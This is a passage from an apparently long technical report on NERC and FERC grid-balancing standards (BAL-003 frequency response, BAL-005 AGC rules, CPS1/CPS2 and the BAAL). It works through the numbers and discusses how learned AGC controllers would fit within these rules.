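| ERCOT (Texas) | 2,750 | 1,209 | 0.405 | −380 | −455 |
| Quebec | 2,000 | none | 0.947 | −211 | −211 |

The maximum allowed drop in frequency is smaller than the drop that would trigger load shedding. In Texas, for example, frequency is meant to stay at or above 59.3 Hz after a 2,750 MW loss, according to Texas RE, the regional entity there. That is 0.7 Hz below normal, but the formula allows a drop of only 0.405 Hz. The limit has to be tighter because BAL-003 measures frequency after it has partly recovered from its lowest point, which it reaches within seconds.

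The Eastern obligation is larger than the formula requires because NERC chose to lower it gradually. It was −1,015 MW per 0.1 Hz under the first version of the standard, which used a design loss of 4,500 MW, the size of an actual event in August 2007. BAL-003-2 provides for annual reductions of 100 MW per 0.1 Hz, which NERC must halt if the measured response falls by more than 10 percent. The obligation was −915 in 2022 and −923 in 2025, still close to its level after the first step. The standard's final target is −787, although its formula gives −764. In the West, the obligation rose from −858 in 2021 to −1,096 in 2022, according to an earlier edition of NERC's allocation table.

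Where an Interconnection has several balancing authorities, NERC divides the obligation by energy:

authority's obligation = Interconnection obligation × (authority's annual generation + annual load) ÷ (Interconnection's annual generation + annual load)

The Tennessee Valley Authority accounted for 320 million of the East's 6,207 million megawatt-hours in 2023, so it was required to provide 5.16 percent of the East's −923 MW per 0.1 Hz, or −47.6 MW per 0.1 Hz. The formula does not depend on the types of plants an authority has. Arizona Public Service, a utility, said it lacked enough fast plants and asked FERC to exclude unresponsive units from the generation figure. NERC replied that this would reward companies for building units that cannot respond, and FERC did not change the formula.

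### An event, a median and a verdict

Each year NERC selects a list of events in which frequency changed suddenly. For each one, the authority compares its net interchange and frequency in roughly the 16 seconds before the event with the averages from about 20 to 52 seconds after it:

response = change in net interchange ÷ (10 × change in frequency)

If exports rise by 12 MW while frequency falls by 0.05 Hz, the response is 12 ÷ (−0.5), or −24 MW per 0.1 Hz. The authority may leave out an event only if its data were corrupt or its energy management system was unavailable. It may correct for unusual loads, but only if it does so for every event in the year, so it can't correct just the events that would hurt its score. The annual Frequency Response Measure is the median of the year's responses, and it must be at least as negative as the obligation.

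Take an eastern authority with 2 percent of the Interconnection's generation and load. It owes 2 percent of −923, or −18.5 MW per 0.1 Hz. A real list is longer, but seven events are enough to show the calculation:

| Event | Change in frequency (Hz) | Change in exports (MW) | Response (MW per 0.1 Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.050 | +12.0 | −24 |
| 2 | −0.040 | +8.8 | −22 |
| 3 | −0.060 | +12.0 | −20 |
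| 4 | −0.050 | +9.5 | −19 |
| 5 | −0.050 | +5.0 | −10 |
| 6 | −0.040 | 0.0 | 0 |
| 7 | −0.080 | −4.0 | +5 |

The median is −19, so the authority passes, even though it delivered about half of its required response in event 5, none in event 6, and drew extra power from its neighbours in event 7, the largest disturbance of the year. If its exports had fallen by 400 MW in event 7 instead of 4 MW, the median would still be −19. The average of the seven actual responses is −12.9, which would clearly fail.

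An authority that fails may face only a mild severity rating. A violation is lower severity if the shortfall is at most 15 percent of the obligation or 15 MW per 0.1 Hz, whichever is greater. The limits for the next two levels are 30 and 45, in the same units. If the authority in the example had supplied no response, it would have been 18.5 MW per 0.1 Hz short, a moderate violation. In NERC's 2025 table, 19 of the 30 eastern authorities owe less than 15 MW per 0.1 Hz, so for them supplying no response would be a lower-severity violation.

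### FERC's doubts about the median

FERC approved the first version, BAL-003-1, in Order No. 794 of January 2014. FERC had earlier proposed telling NERC to replace the median with a more appropriate method. The main alternative was linear regression, which fits a line to all the events and gives the large ones more weight. For the seven events above, a line through the origin gives −10.0, barely half the obligation.

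NERC, industry associations and a council of grid operators opposed the change. Interchange moves for many reasons in any half-minute, and in a small area those movements can obscure the response to frequency. A few outliers could then shift a regression line substantially but would have little effect on a median. The associations added that the median was simpler and had consistently given more conservative results in the drafting team's tests. That finding depends on the data, and in the example above the median is by far the more lenient method because the bad results came in the larger events.

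The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal power agency in the Northwest, objected that a median gives small and large disturbances equal weight. It also said that a target of 20 to 30 events a year could fill the list with losses under 400 MW, and that it is risky to infer from these what would happen after a loss of 2,000 MW. It suggested using only losses of at least 1,000 MW or events in which frequency fell below 59.9 Hz.

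FERC accepted the median for the initial implementation, reasoning that it handled outliers better and that regression would add complexity. But FERC also said that regression, which NERC's technical report had recommended, could improve the standard in the long term, and it ordered NERC to compare the two methods after two years of experience. BAL-003-2, which FERC approved in 2020, still uses the median.

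Using the median is defensible for noisy data, but it discounts real failures to respond along with bad readings. If a learned controller behaved well in most events and badly in a few unusual ones, its balancing authority's annual measure would look the same as if it had behaved well in all of them.

### Mostly a test of governors, inverters and load

FERC distinguished BAL-003 from AGC when it set the risk rating for the standard's main requirement. NERC had proposed "medium", arguing that the bias setting in a balancing authority's ACE would support frequency even if the authority's measured response fell short. FERC ordered a "high" rating, reasoning that ACE feeds secondary control, while the requirement concerns the primary control that has to stop a fall in frequency within seconds.

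The measurement includes everything that changes an area's interchange. Bonneville pointed out that this includes the natural response of loads and changes in transmission losses as well as generator output. The measurement also includes some AGC action. NERC's drafting team acknowledged that AGC would have more effect between 20 and 52 seconds than earlier, but chose that window because it would also reveal plants that had responded and then backed off.

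A balancing authority can therefore fail BAL-003 even with a perfect AGC system, if too few of its plants have working governors and room to raise output. The grid operators' council complained to FERC that balancing authorities were responsible for a response that mainly generators could provide, and the standard places no obligation on generators. FERC refused a general waiver. It said that authorities could form groups to share the obligation, and that a lack of available resources might count in an authority's favour in an enforcement case, depending on how hard the authority had tried to obtain them.

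### How the measure sets AGC's bias

BAL-003's strongest link to AGC is the Frequency Bias Setting, B. In an Interconnection with several balancing authorities, an authority with a fixed bias must set B to a value it chooses between 100 and 125 percent of its Frequency Response Measure, or to its share of a minimum that NERC determines for the Interconnection, whichever is larger in magnitude.

The minimum affects the settings used in practice. In November 2024, NERC's table put it at 0.9 percent of peak demand, which gave the Tennessee Valley Authority a minimum of −283.3 MW per 0.1 Hz. The setting that took effect the following summer was −251.7, according to NERC's *OY 2025 Frequency Bias Annual Calculations* (2025). The settings for both the authority and Southern Company almost exactly match their shares of 0.8 percent of peak demand, so NERC appears to have lowered the minimum in between.

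To see what a wrong bias does, take an area whose true response is 100 MW per 0.1 Hz. A plant fails in a neighbour's area and frequency settles at 59.95 Hz. Governors and loads raise the first area's exports by 50 MW, which is what the Interconnection needs. What AGC does next depends on B:

| B (MW per 0.1 Hz) | Extra exports that ACE allows for (MW) | ACE (MW) | What AGC does |
|---|---|---|---|
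| −125 | 62.5 | −12.5 | Adds 12.5 MW |
| −100 | 50 | 0 | Nothing |
| −80 | 40 | +10 | Removes 10 MW |
| −40 | 20 | +30 | Removes 30 MW |

With B at −40, AGC treats 30 of the 50 MW as surplus and tries to remove it. If ACE stayed at +30 MW, the textbook controller described earlier would call for a cut of about 12 MW after 20 seconds and 24 MW after 52 seconds. One area doing this would hardly affect frequency in a large Interconnection. But if every area except the one that lost the plant had a bias only 40 percent as large as its true response, together they would supply only 40 percent of that response at any given frequency. Frequency would then sink towards 59.875 Hz, instead of holding at 59.95 Hz, until the area that lost the plant replaced the lost power.

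The annual rule tends to correct such an error. Suppose AGC removes an average of 10 MW from the area's exports during the measurement window in a typical event. The area's measured response is then 40 ÷ (−0.5), or −80 MW per 0.1 Hz, and it must raise its bias from −40 to at least −80 the following year. With the new bias, AGC removes less, so the measured response moves closer to −100, which in turn moves the bias closer to −100.

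But the correction arrives late. Events from December 2023 to November 2024 determined the bias settings for June 2025 to May 2026. An authority that adds many batteries in the meantime could have a much larger response than its bias allows for. Also, because the measure is a median, an authority that sets its bias equal to it will respond more strongly than its bias in about half of the events. In each of those events, AGC has some surplus response to remove. Raising the bias to 125 percent of the median provides a margin against this.

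Authorities may instead use a bias that varies with conditions, and the rule for them is looser. The bias must always be below zero, and it must be at least as large in magnitude as the authority's obligation whenever frequency is more than 0.036 Hz from 60 Hz. The obligation can be far smaller than the true response. In the East, bias settings in 2025 totaled −4,714 MW per 0.1 Hz, about five times the Interconnection's obligation. The authority in the table above might have an obligation of only about −20 MW per 0.1 Hz, and a variable bias of that size would satisfy the rule while AGC cancelled 40 of the 50 MW. A learned model could estimate bias from current conditions under this rule, but compliance would not show that its estimates were good.

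### When plants withdraw their response too soon

Software inside a power plant can also cancel its frequency response. Besides the governor, many plants have a slower controller that holds output at a requested number of megawatts. Soon after the governor raises output, this controller lowers it again. If this happens before AGC has arranged replacement power, frequency falls again. FERC warned that such a drop could trigger load shedding and possibly cascading outages, and proposed ordering NERC to revise BAL-003-1 to address the problem.

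Bonneville shared the concern and supplied a recording of a combined-cycle plant withdrawing its response. It suggested giving plant controllers a frequency bias term, like the one in ACE, to raise their output targets while frequency was low. NERC argued that a balancing authority whose plants backed off between 20 and 52 seconds after a disturbance would already get a worse score, and that the problem lay with generators, which the standard did not cover. FERC dropped the proposal and asked NERC to keep studying the issue in its annual analyses.

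The 52-second cutoff weakens NERC's argument as it applies to AGC. Secondary control acts mostly after the first minute, so an AGC system that began cutting output at 60 seconds would not affect the Frequency Response Measure. Any penalty would have to come from CPS1 or the BAAL.

Those two tests at least discourage AGC from cancelling the governors' response. The industry associations told FERC that AGC might sometimes order a unit to reduce output after a disturbance, to bring down a positive ACE and meet CPS2. CPS2 no longer applies, and a surplus improves the CPS1 score while frequency is low. A controller trained to maximise CPS1 would therefore have an incentive to leave the governors' extra output in place. One trained only to keep ACE near zero could learn to remove that output whenever B was too small.

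### Texas scores each generator

Texas RE's *Primary Frequency Response in the ERCOT Region*, a draft of the regional standard BAL-001-TRE-3, requires generator owners to keep governors in service when a unit is online, with limited exceptions. Most units may ignore frequency errors of up to 0.017 Hz, a range called the deadband. Their droop, the governor setting that determines how strongly output reacts to frequency, may be no more than 5 percent.

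The balancing authority then compares each unit's actual response with the response those settings should produce:

expected response = control range × (size of frequency error − deadband) ÷ (60 × droop − deadband)

A battery that can charge or discharge at 100 MW has a control range of 200 MW. If frequency drops from 60 to 59.92 Hz, the battery should add 200 × 0.063 ÷ 2.983, or about 4.2 MW. If it adds 3.4 MW, it scores about 0.8. The method also adjusts for any change in output already under way and for the physics of particular turbines.

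Every unit gets two scores per event, each limited to between 0 and 2. The initial score covers 20 to 52 seconds after the event, the same window as BAL-003. The sustained score compares the unit's best response between 46 and 60 seconds with what it should have been delivering at 46 seconds, so it detects many plants that respond and then reduce their response. Each score must average at least 0.75 over 12 months, or over the last eight events if the unit took part in fewer than eight that year.

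This test uses an average, so it penalizes occasional failures more than a median would. A unit that scored 1.0 in five events and zero in three would average 0.625 and commit a moderate violation, although its median would be 1.0. The balancing authority may exclude events for legitimate operating reasons, such as a boiler pump at its limit. It also tracks the whole Interconnection's combined response over the last six events and must act if that response falls below an annual minimum, for example by ordering changes to governor settings. Texas thus combines measured results with detailed equipment rules, at a level where an engineer can identify which machine failed to respond.

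According to Texas RE's *Project SAR-013 Comment and Ballot Period* (2025), the revision would define how batteries are scored, clarify who decides when a unit with a failing average may start over, and let resources not qualified to provide operating reserves widen their deadband to 0.036 Hz with the balancing authority's approval. A unit with the wider deadband would not respond at 59.97 Hz, when most others would have begun to. A solar developer asked for published approval criteria so that the exception would not become the default. In Texas RE's *SAR 013 SDT's Response to Comments*, the drafters replied that the standard did not need them.

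The revision went to ballot in autumn 2025. The drafting team met that December and planned another meeting for March 2026 to decide how to proceed, according to Texas RE's *Member Representatives Committee Meeting* (2026). Texas RE posted a further draft in May 2026. FERC's reporting rules in the Federal Register (2026) still referred to the second version, BAL-001-TRE-2, that month.

### The stalled replacement, BAL-003-3

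NERC has been working on a successor to BAL-003-2 since 2020 and put drafts to ballot in 2022 and 2023. NERC's *Project 2017-01 Modifications to BAL-003* lists aims that include obligations reflecting the generation mix and the response of loads, and a measure under which one authority's strong performance does not lower another's score. This can happen now because governors have deadbands. If the neighbours' response keeps frequency from falling far, an authority's own governors may hardly react, and it records a weak response.

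NERC's *Project 2017-01 Modifications to BAL-003* (2025) records that by August 2025 the drafters were preparing a third version, which they hoped to post by the end of the year. Its first rule was a planning requirement, and another rule covered governor settings. Depending on the final wording, part of the standard could shift from assessing past response to requiring authorities to plan for future response.

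The August 2026 draft of NERC's *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (2026) now lists the project among those to resubmit under a new standards process, which NERC expects to have fully in place in the second half of 2027. NERC would then decide whether to resume developing the standard, so BAL-003-2 and its median are likely to remain for some time.

The drafters have also found that frequency in the West sometimes returns to schedule within the 20-to-52-second window, and they suspect that batteries are improving the response. The formula divides by the change in frequency, which is close to zero in these events, so they do not meet the selection criteria. The drafters decided to ask western authorities for data on the events and on how much battery capacity was installed at the time. Until the criteria change, the annual median will leave out some of the events in which frequency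 recovered fastest.

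## What do the rules still prescribe about the control system itself?

NERC's rules prescribe in detail how a balancing authority measures its area control error (ACE), but they contain few requirements for the controller that acts on it. An older standard, BAL-005-0, also required authorities to run AGC continuously and to hold reserves that AGC could control. NERC later called both duties redundant, and FERC approved their removal.

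### What the 2005 standard required

NERC's *Automatic Generation Control* (BAL-005-0, 2005) had 17 requirements, three of which dealt with AGC directly. R2 required each authority to maintain enough regulating reserve, meaning capacity that AGC can raise or lower, to meet the control performance standard. R6 required AGC to compute ACE by comparing actual interchange with scheduled interchange plus the frequency bias obligation. R7 required the authority to operate AGC continuously unless this harmed the Interconnection's reliability. If AGC failed, operators had to adjust generation by hand to keep interchange on schedule.

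Many of the other requirements concerned equipment. Each authority needed redundant frequency meters, and the spare had to take over automatically when the first one failed. Power transducers, which convert a measured flow into a signal, had to be accurate to 0.25 percent of full scale, or 2.5 MW on a device that reads up to 1,000 MW. Control centres and other critical locations needed backup power supplies, and authorities had to test them periodically.

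One rule barred an authority from filtering the power-flow and ACE signals used to calculate its performance before transmitting them. The only exception was for anti-aliasing filters on tie lines, which remove fluctuations too fast for the sampling rate to capture. AGC could still act on a smoothed ACE, as the textbook loop does, but the authority's score had to be calculated from the raw signal. The rule would also have applied to a learned model that cleaned up noisy telemetry.

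Even this standard did not prescribe the control algorithm. R6 covered AGC only up to the calculation of ACE, and no requirement covered the gains, the control filter or how AGC divided a correction among plants. The standard's compliance measures and levels of non-compliance were also left blank, so it did not define how long an interruption had to last before AGC was no longer running "continuously".

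### What FERC asked for in 2007

FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System* (2007), known as Order No. 693, made the standards mandatory. It approved 83 of the 107 standards NERC had submitted and ordered improvements to 56 of the 83, including BAL-005-0. The Large Public Power Council, an association of utilities, objected that BAL-005-0 was ambiguous without compliance measures. FERC replied that each requirement was clear enough to enforce as it stood.

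FERC's instructions to NERC for the next version had four parts:

- Develop a process to calculate the minimum regulating reserve an authority must have at any given time, taking into account expected changes in load and generation and the ramping of scheduled transactions.
- Change the title so that it did not favour generators, and let technically qualified demand-side resources count as regulating reserve.
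- Specify the transmission or backup plans an authority needs when it receives regulation from outside its area over non-firm service, which the provider can interrupt.
- Add levels of non-compliance and a measure for verifying the minimum AGC or regulating reserve.

The first and last parts would have let an auditor check an authority's capability before anything went wrong. Suppose a calculation showed that an authority needed 50 MW of regulating reserve for the next hour, 30 MW for random swings in demand and 20 MW for a scheduled ramp. If the authority had only 35 MW under AGC, an auditor could have found a violation even if demand stayed steady and ACE never left its limits. FERC did not supply a formula, and nobody commented on its proposal for a verification measure.

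NERC never put such a calculation into BAL-005. Instead, with FERC's approval, it retired R2, the requirement to hold regulating reserve, effective January 2014. R2 was one of a group of requirements that NERC retired because it judged that they did little or nothing for reliability. In an April 2016 petition, NERC told FERC that its proposals satisfied all the remaining directives on BAL-005. It treated the directive on demand-side reserves as settled, partly because the reserve requirement no longer existed and partly because other balancing standards already allowed demand-side resources.

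FERC accepted this in Order No. 836, *Balancing Authority Control, Inadvertent Interchange, and Facility Interconnection Reliability Standards* (2017). The order lists the 2007 directives, including the minimum reserve and its verification, but FERC approved the new standard without asking for either. BAL-002 still requires contingency reserve for the sudden loss of a plant. For ordinary variations in demand, a balancing authority decides how much capacity to put under AGC, and CPS1 and the BAAL show afterwards whether it was enough.

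### From equipment to a process

The 2016 petition also contained the new definition of AGC as a process. It differs in four ways from the wording in NERC's *Glossary of Terms Used in Reliability Standards* (2007):

| | 2007 definition | Definition FERC approved in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| What AGC is | Equipment | A process |
| What it adjusts | Generation | Demand, resources or both |
| Where it acts from | A central location | Not specified |
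| What it is for | Maintaining the interchange schedule plus frequency bias | Helping to keep Reporting ACE within the bounds NERC's standards require |

The last row matters most for how a controller may behave. Under the older definition, the purpose of AGC was to hold a schedule, which amounts to driving ACE towards zero. The newer definition allows ACE to vary within the bounds, so it suits a controller that leaves harmless errors uncorrected to reduce wear on machinery. The definition now also depends on the performance standards, so if NERC tightened the BAAL, the purpose of AGC would change without any edit to the glossary.

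Dropping the central location from the definition could matter for some learned designs, such as a group of controllers at different sites, each trained to adjust its own plants and coordinate with the others. Such a group would have fitted the older wording poorly, but it can count as AGC under the newer wording if the process as a whole is automatic and helps control Reporting ACE.

The glossary still fixes the ACE calculation that R6 once described. NERC moved three of the old requirements into the glossary definitions behind Reporting ACE. They cover which interchange schedules to count, how to treat schedules that vary in real time, and how to include ramps between schedules. BAL-005-1 dropped the explicit ban on filtering, but the 2016 definition described Reporting ACE as made up of "scan rate values", which makes a smoothed version hard to justify.

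### What BAL-005-1 protects

The replacement standard, BAL-005-1, took effect at the start of 2019 under the timetable FERC approved. The standard's text, NERC's *Balancing Authority Control*, has seven requirements. They all concern the data or the system behind Reporting ACE, and none mentions AGC.

Two requirements set a minimum availability over each calendar year. In a year of 365 days they work out as follows:

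| Equipment | Minimum availability | Time it may be out of service | Severe violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency meters | 99.95 percent | About 4.4 hours | More than about 7 hours |
| System that calculates Reporting ACE | 99.5 percent | About 44 hours | More than about 70 hours |

The frequency meters must also be accurate to 0.001 Hz. For an authority with a Frequency Bias Setting of −100 MW per 0.1 Hz, an error of that size changes ACE by 1 MW. The rule no longer sets accuracy limits for power transducers and other instruments. NERC said that narrowing it to the frequency equipment needed for AGC and Reporting ACE kept costs in proportion to the benefit. The utilities Xcel and FirstEnergy had complained to FERC about the old rule's scope.

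When an authority cannot calculate Reporting ACE for more than 30 consecutive minutes, it must tell its reliability coordinator within 45 minutes of the start of the problem. BAL-005-0 also required notification but set no deadline. Notice after 52 minutes is now a moderate violation, and after more than an hour it is a severe one.

Neighbouring authorities must use a common source of readings for each tie line and for each transfer they treat as a tie line. Suppose a line carries 500 MW from one area to another. If the exporter's meter reads 500 MW and the importer's reads 494 MW, the two readings don't cancel, and the sum of all ACEs is 6 MW too high. If both use the meter that reads 494 MW, the exporter's ACE is 6 MW too low and the importer's is 6 MW too high, but the sum is correct. Sharing a meter therefore preserves the relationship between individual scores and the Interconnection's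 frequency, even when the reading is wrong.

The two authorities need a second measurement to find the wrong reading. BAL-005-1 also requires a common, time-synchronised source for the energy that crosses each tie in an hour. In the example, the readings taken every few seconds would add up to 494 MWh over the hour, while an accurate energy meter would show 500 MWh. NERC expects each authority's error-checking process to make this comparison, to compare its hourly totals with its neighbour's, and to include a way of resolving any difference. A learned controller would use the same data, so if it trained on a year of ACE with an undetected 6 MW error, it could learn to keep the area 6 MW out of balance.

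Operators must also be able to see flags that mark missing or invalid data. BAL-005-1 does not specify what AGC must do when a flag appears, so a balancing authority could comply by having its controller either hold the last set points or continue on estimated values.

The 99.5 percent requirement applies to the calculation of Reporting ACE, not to the controller. An authority could leave AGC switched off all year and still comply with BAL-005-1, as long as it kept calculating ACE. It might not be able to pass CPS1 and stay within the BAAL by manual control, though, and those tests now serve most of R7's former purpose. NERC included R7 in a group of requirements it called redundant and ineffective, and Order No. 836 did not discuss R7 separately.

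Removing R7 makes it easier to try out a learned controller. Under the old rule, an operator could switch off working AGC only if running it would harm the Interconnection's reliability, and a vague suspicion about a neural network might not have met that test. Under BAL-005-1, the operator can switch to a conventional controller or manual control at any time without justifying the decision under the standard.

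### The argument over backup power

FERC questioned one of the retirements, that of R15 in the old standard. R15 required backup power at control centres and other critical locations so that AGC and vital recording equipment would keep running when the normal supply failed. FERC observed that this kept the primary control centre usable and avoided the risks of moving operations to a backup site. It asked whether the new standard's performance requirements would achieve the same thing.

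NERC and the trade associations answered that the new availability targets would work better than R15. They argued that R15 covered only the power supply, while the targets covered everything that could interrupt the calculation of ACE, including meters and communications, and that an authority could not meet them without reliable backup power. NERC also relied on EOP-008-1, which requires a balancing authority to have a backup control centre and a plan for continuing to operate if it loses the primary one.

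Some comments exposed gaps in this argument. The trade associations conceded that EOP-008-1 did not ensure that AGC would keep operating during a power failure. The Bonneville Power Administration supported retiring R15 but said that without it, there would be no enforceable requirement for backup power to frequency meters. Jonathan Appelbaum, who filed his own comments, pointed to the violent windstorm in Virginia in June 2012. A federal investigation had found that communications failed there largely because of avoidable planning and system failures, including a lack of working backup power. He warned that if a rule specified only a function, companies could exploit it by installing too little redundancy.

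FERC then asked for evidence of what companies did in practice. NERC surveyed nine organisations that acted as balancing authorities, reliability coordinators or transmission operators. All nine had backup power at both their primary and backup control centres, and most tested it every month. Several had installed it before the standards became mandatory and said they would keep it whether or not R15 remained in force. The sample was small compared with the 99 balancing authorities in the United States at the time, but NERC said it included a range of sizes and types.

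FERC allowed R15 to be retired. It concluded that the performance obligations would keep AGC running and that companies would probably keep their backup power supplies, but it reserved the right to revisit the issue if they did not.

FERC's first reason is the weaker one. NERC had claimed that the target for frequency meters would ensure "virtual" continuous operation of AGC, but a meter can work while the server that runs AGC has no power. The target for the ACE system helps more if AGC runs on the same computers. Even then, an annual average allows a long failure when control is most needed. For example, an authority could lose its frequency meters for four hours on the hottest afternoon of the year and stay within its allowance. BAL-001-2 would not score the minutes without valid frequency data.

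The second reason, the survey, is more convincing. Companies had kept backup generators for years for their own protection, so removing the rule was unlikely to change much. FERC would have less evidence if it used the same reasoning for learned controllers, because utilities have not had decades to establish how to test them.

### The retired rule on inadvertent interchange

Order No. 836 also ended BAL-006-2, a standard on inadvertent interchange, which is the difference between the energy an authority exchanged with its neighbours and the energy it had scheduled. In 2007, FERC had wanted NERC to add measures for large accumulated balances. FERC accepted that these balances posed no immediate threat to reliability, but saw them as a sign that an authority was depending on its neighbours and balancing its own area poorly.

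Several companies opposed the measures. MidAmerican, a utility, attributed large balances to telemetry failures, scheduling errors and AGC malfunctions, and said that other standards already covered these problems. The Tennessee Valley Authority argued that if a balancing authority misused the Interconnection in this way, its control performance results would show it. NERC took a similar position in 2016. It described most of BAL-006-2 as energy accounting, moved the standard's rule on common data sources into BAL-005-1, and replaced the rest with a non-binding guideline.

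The control performance results can miss such a balance. Suppose an authority with a bias of −100 MW per 0.1 Hz is short by a constant 5 MW all year, and frequency averages exactly 60 Hz. Over 8,760 hours, it takes 43,800 MWh of unscheduled energy from its neighbours. Its ACE adds slightly to the frequency error when frequency is low and reduces it slightly when frequency is high, and the two effects cancel over the year. The authority scores 200 percent on CPS1 and, in the Eastern Interconnection, stays far inside its BAAL, which is still 54 MW when frequency reaches a trigger limit.

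A shortage of 5 MW endangers nobody, so NERC had good reason to treat the matter as commercial. But the accumulated balance also offers an easy way to detect a controller with a small, persistent error. NERC said that authorities routinely track this balance for accounting, so the information should still exist, but no reliability standard now requires anyone to investigate it.

### Other rules that reach the software

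Several NERC rules outside the balancing standards affect AGC indirectly. NERC's Rules of Procedure require an organisation to be certified before operating as a balancing authority. A review team examines its staff, procedures, facilities and tools to assess whether it can perform that role, but the rules contain no criterion for passing or failing a control algorithm. A later change to the energy management system, the software suite that usually contains AGC, can prompt another review if it materially affects what operators can see or do.

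The rules also cover the people who supervise AGC. PER-003 requires an authority to staff its real-time operating positions with NERC-certified operators, and PER-005 requires it to train them systematically for the tasks they perform. TOP-001 requires the authority to act to maintain reliability in its area, either directly or by issuing operating instructions, so it can't excuse inaction by pointing out that the software recommended nothing.

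Cybersecurity rules come closest to regulating changes to the code. CIP-010 requires companies to authorise changes to the software on important control systems and to check that the changes have not weakened security controls. For the systems with the highest potential impact, companies must also test changes before putting them into production, where technically feasible. These tests concern security, so a new controller could pass all of them and still regulate frequency badly.

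Learned controllers also raise the question of what counts as a software change under CIP-010. Installing a new version of an AGC program plainly does. But an authority that retrains a network every night and loads only the new parameters could argue that only the data have changed, even though the controller might behave quite differently the next morning. A cautious authority would put new parameters through the same approval as new code.

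NERC does require a design review before remedial action schemes enter service. These automatic systems take preset actions, such as disconnecting generators, when particular faults occur. FERC approved a revised standard for them on the same day as BAL-005-1, so its choice to leave AGC's design unreviewed did not come from a general objection to design review.

### How NERC enforces the rules

Enforcement relies on stored data. BAL-005-0 required authorities to keep records of seven quantities for at least a year at the original sampling rate. These were ACE, actual and scheduled frequency, actual and scheduled interchange, the meter correction and the bias setting. At one scan every six seconds, that is about 5.3 million readings of each quantity a year. On request, an authority had a week to supply its one-minute averages of ACE and frequency error. For a disturbance, it had to supply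 every scan from two minutes before the event to 30 minutes after it.

Authorities must keep evidence for BAL-005-1 for as long as they do for BAL-001-2. If the last audit was before that retention period began, NERC or the regional entity may ask for other evidence that covers the whole time since the audit. Besides audits, NERC and the regional entities use spot checks and investigations, and authorities can report their own violations. An authority will often be the first to know of a violation, because it calculates CPS1 every month and its own software can count the minutes beyond the BAAL.

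The penalty for a violation depends partly on its risk rating and severity level. Every requirement in BAL-005-1 has a medium risk rating, but the severity levels can rank violations oddly. Designing a system to scan every seven seconds instead of six is a severe violation, because the scan-rate rule has no milder level. Losing the ACE calculation for a total of 60 hours in a year is only a moderate violation.

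The Federal Power Act requires a penalty to be reasonably related to the seriousness of the violation and to take account of timely efforts to fix it. The maximum penalty is more than $1 million per violation per day. FERC can review a penalty that NERC or a regional entity imposes.

The authority must also correct the problem, and NERC's procedures call for a mitigation plan that identifies the cause of the violation and explains how the authority will prevent another. Regulators may then have reason to examine the controller itself. Suppose a learned controller held an area beyond its BAAL for 50 minutes. The stored ACE and frequency data would show when the error began and how long it lasted, but not why the controller failed to correct it. To find out, the authority would need the controller's inputs, the set points it sent and the exact version of the neural network that was running.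 Neither BAL-001-2 nor BAL-005-1 specifically requires the authority to keep those records.

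## What happened on the grid when the measures changed?

North American balancing authorities have worked under three sets of balancing rules since 1973, and each new set let most of them leave more area control error (ACE) uncorrected. The fullest record of the latest change comes from a trial in the Western Interconnection. After participants no longer had to meet CPS2, a fixed megawatt limit on ACE, frequency varied more but stayed within its one-minute target. Larger ACE also contributed to some overloads on transmission paths.

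### The rules of 1973

The first set had two criteria. According to NERC, A1 required an authority's ACE to return to zero within ten minutes of last being there, and A2 required the average ACE in each ten-minute period to stay within limits.

Under A1, a controller had to bring ACE back to zero about six times an hour. An ACE that swung between +200 and −200 MW every few minutes satisfied A1, while a steady error of 5 MW did not. If the 5 MW was a shortage and the Interconnection had too much power, the controller still had to call for more generation, which pushed frequency further from schedule.

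NERC criticizes these criteria for having no theoretical justification, treating a large ACE like a small one regardless of its direction, and not accounting for frequency.

### CPS1 and CPS2

In 1996 NERC approved a policy with three tests: CPS1, CPS2 and a disturbance standard, the forerunner of BAL-002. CPS1 brought frequency into the score. CPS2 resembled A2, but an authority could miss the limit some of the time. Under NERC's *Real Power Balancing Control Performance* (2005), the text of BAL-001-0, average ACE had to stay within a limit called L10 in at least 90 percent of the ten-minute periods in each calendar month:

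L10 = 1.65 × epsilon 10 × √((−10 × B) × (−10 × Bs))

Bs is the sum of the bias settings of all authorities in the Interconnection, and epsilon 10 is the target RMS value for ten-minute frequency error.

This formula follows from a simple statistical model in which the authorities' ten-minute ACEs are independent and each has a variance proportional to its authority's bias. The ACEs add up to the total bias times the frequency error, so frequency meets epsilon 10 if each authority's RMS ACE equals epsilon 10 times the square root in the formula. Normally distributed ACEs stay within 1.65 times their RMS value 90 percent of the time, which is the pass mark.

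Take the eastern authority from earlier sections, with a B of −100 MW per 0.1 Hz. With an epsilon 10 of 0.0057 Hz and the East's 2025 bias total of −4,714 MW per 0.1 Hz, its L10 would be

1.65 × 0.0057 × √(1,000 × 47,140) = about 65 MW.

A 30-day month has 4,320 ten-minute periods, so the authority could exceed 65 MW in 432 of them, or 72 hours, and still pass. CPS2 did not limit how large the error could be in those periods or how many could be consecutive. Tracking the running average within each period could also help a controller meet CPS2, because five minutes at −100 MW followed by five at +100 MW counted as zero. Once the average was certain to finish outside L10, reducing the error had no effect on the CPS2 result until the next period began.

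CPS2 could also conflict with CPS1. Suppose the authority had a surplus of 80 MW while frequency was 59.97 Hz. The surplus helped the Interconnection, and CPS1 for that minute was about 941 percent. But 80 MW was outside L10, so CPS2 gave the controller a reason to cut generation by at least 15 MW. NERC acknowledged that CPS2 often gave an authority reason to move its ACE in the opposite direction from what would help frequency.

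### What the ACE limit let controllers do

The Balancing Authority ACE Limit (BAAL) removed that conflict because it does not restrict a surplus at low frequency. It does restrict a shortage, but for this authority it is looser than L10 until the frequency error reaches about 0.045 Hz.

| Rules | Limit on ACE | Does it depend on frequency? | What a controller could leave uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
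| A1 and A2, from 1973 | Return to zero within ten minutes; ten-minute average within limits | No | Short swings |
| CPS1 and CPS2, from 1996 | Ten-minute average within L10 in 90 percent of periods | Only through CPS1 | Errors inside L10, and larger ones for up to 72 hours a month |
| CPS1 and BAAL, enforced from July 2016 | Within the BAAL, except for runs of up to 30 minutes | Yes | Errors that help frequency, and large harmful ones while frequency is close to schedule |

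At 59.99 Hz, the authority's BAAL is −292 MW. A controller could leave a 100 MW shortage uncorrected for a whole day at that frequency, as long as better minutes elsewhere in the year kept the authority's CPS1 score up. Under CPS2, the same shortage would have used up a third of the 72 hours allowed each month. The new rule is stricter when frequency is far from schedule, because the authority can no longer run a large harmful error for hours and count that time toward the 10 percent of the month that CPS2 allowed.

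### The eastern trial

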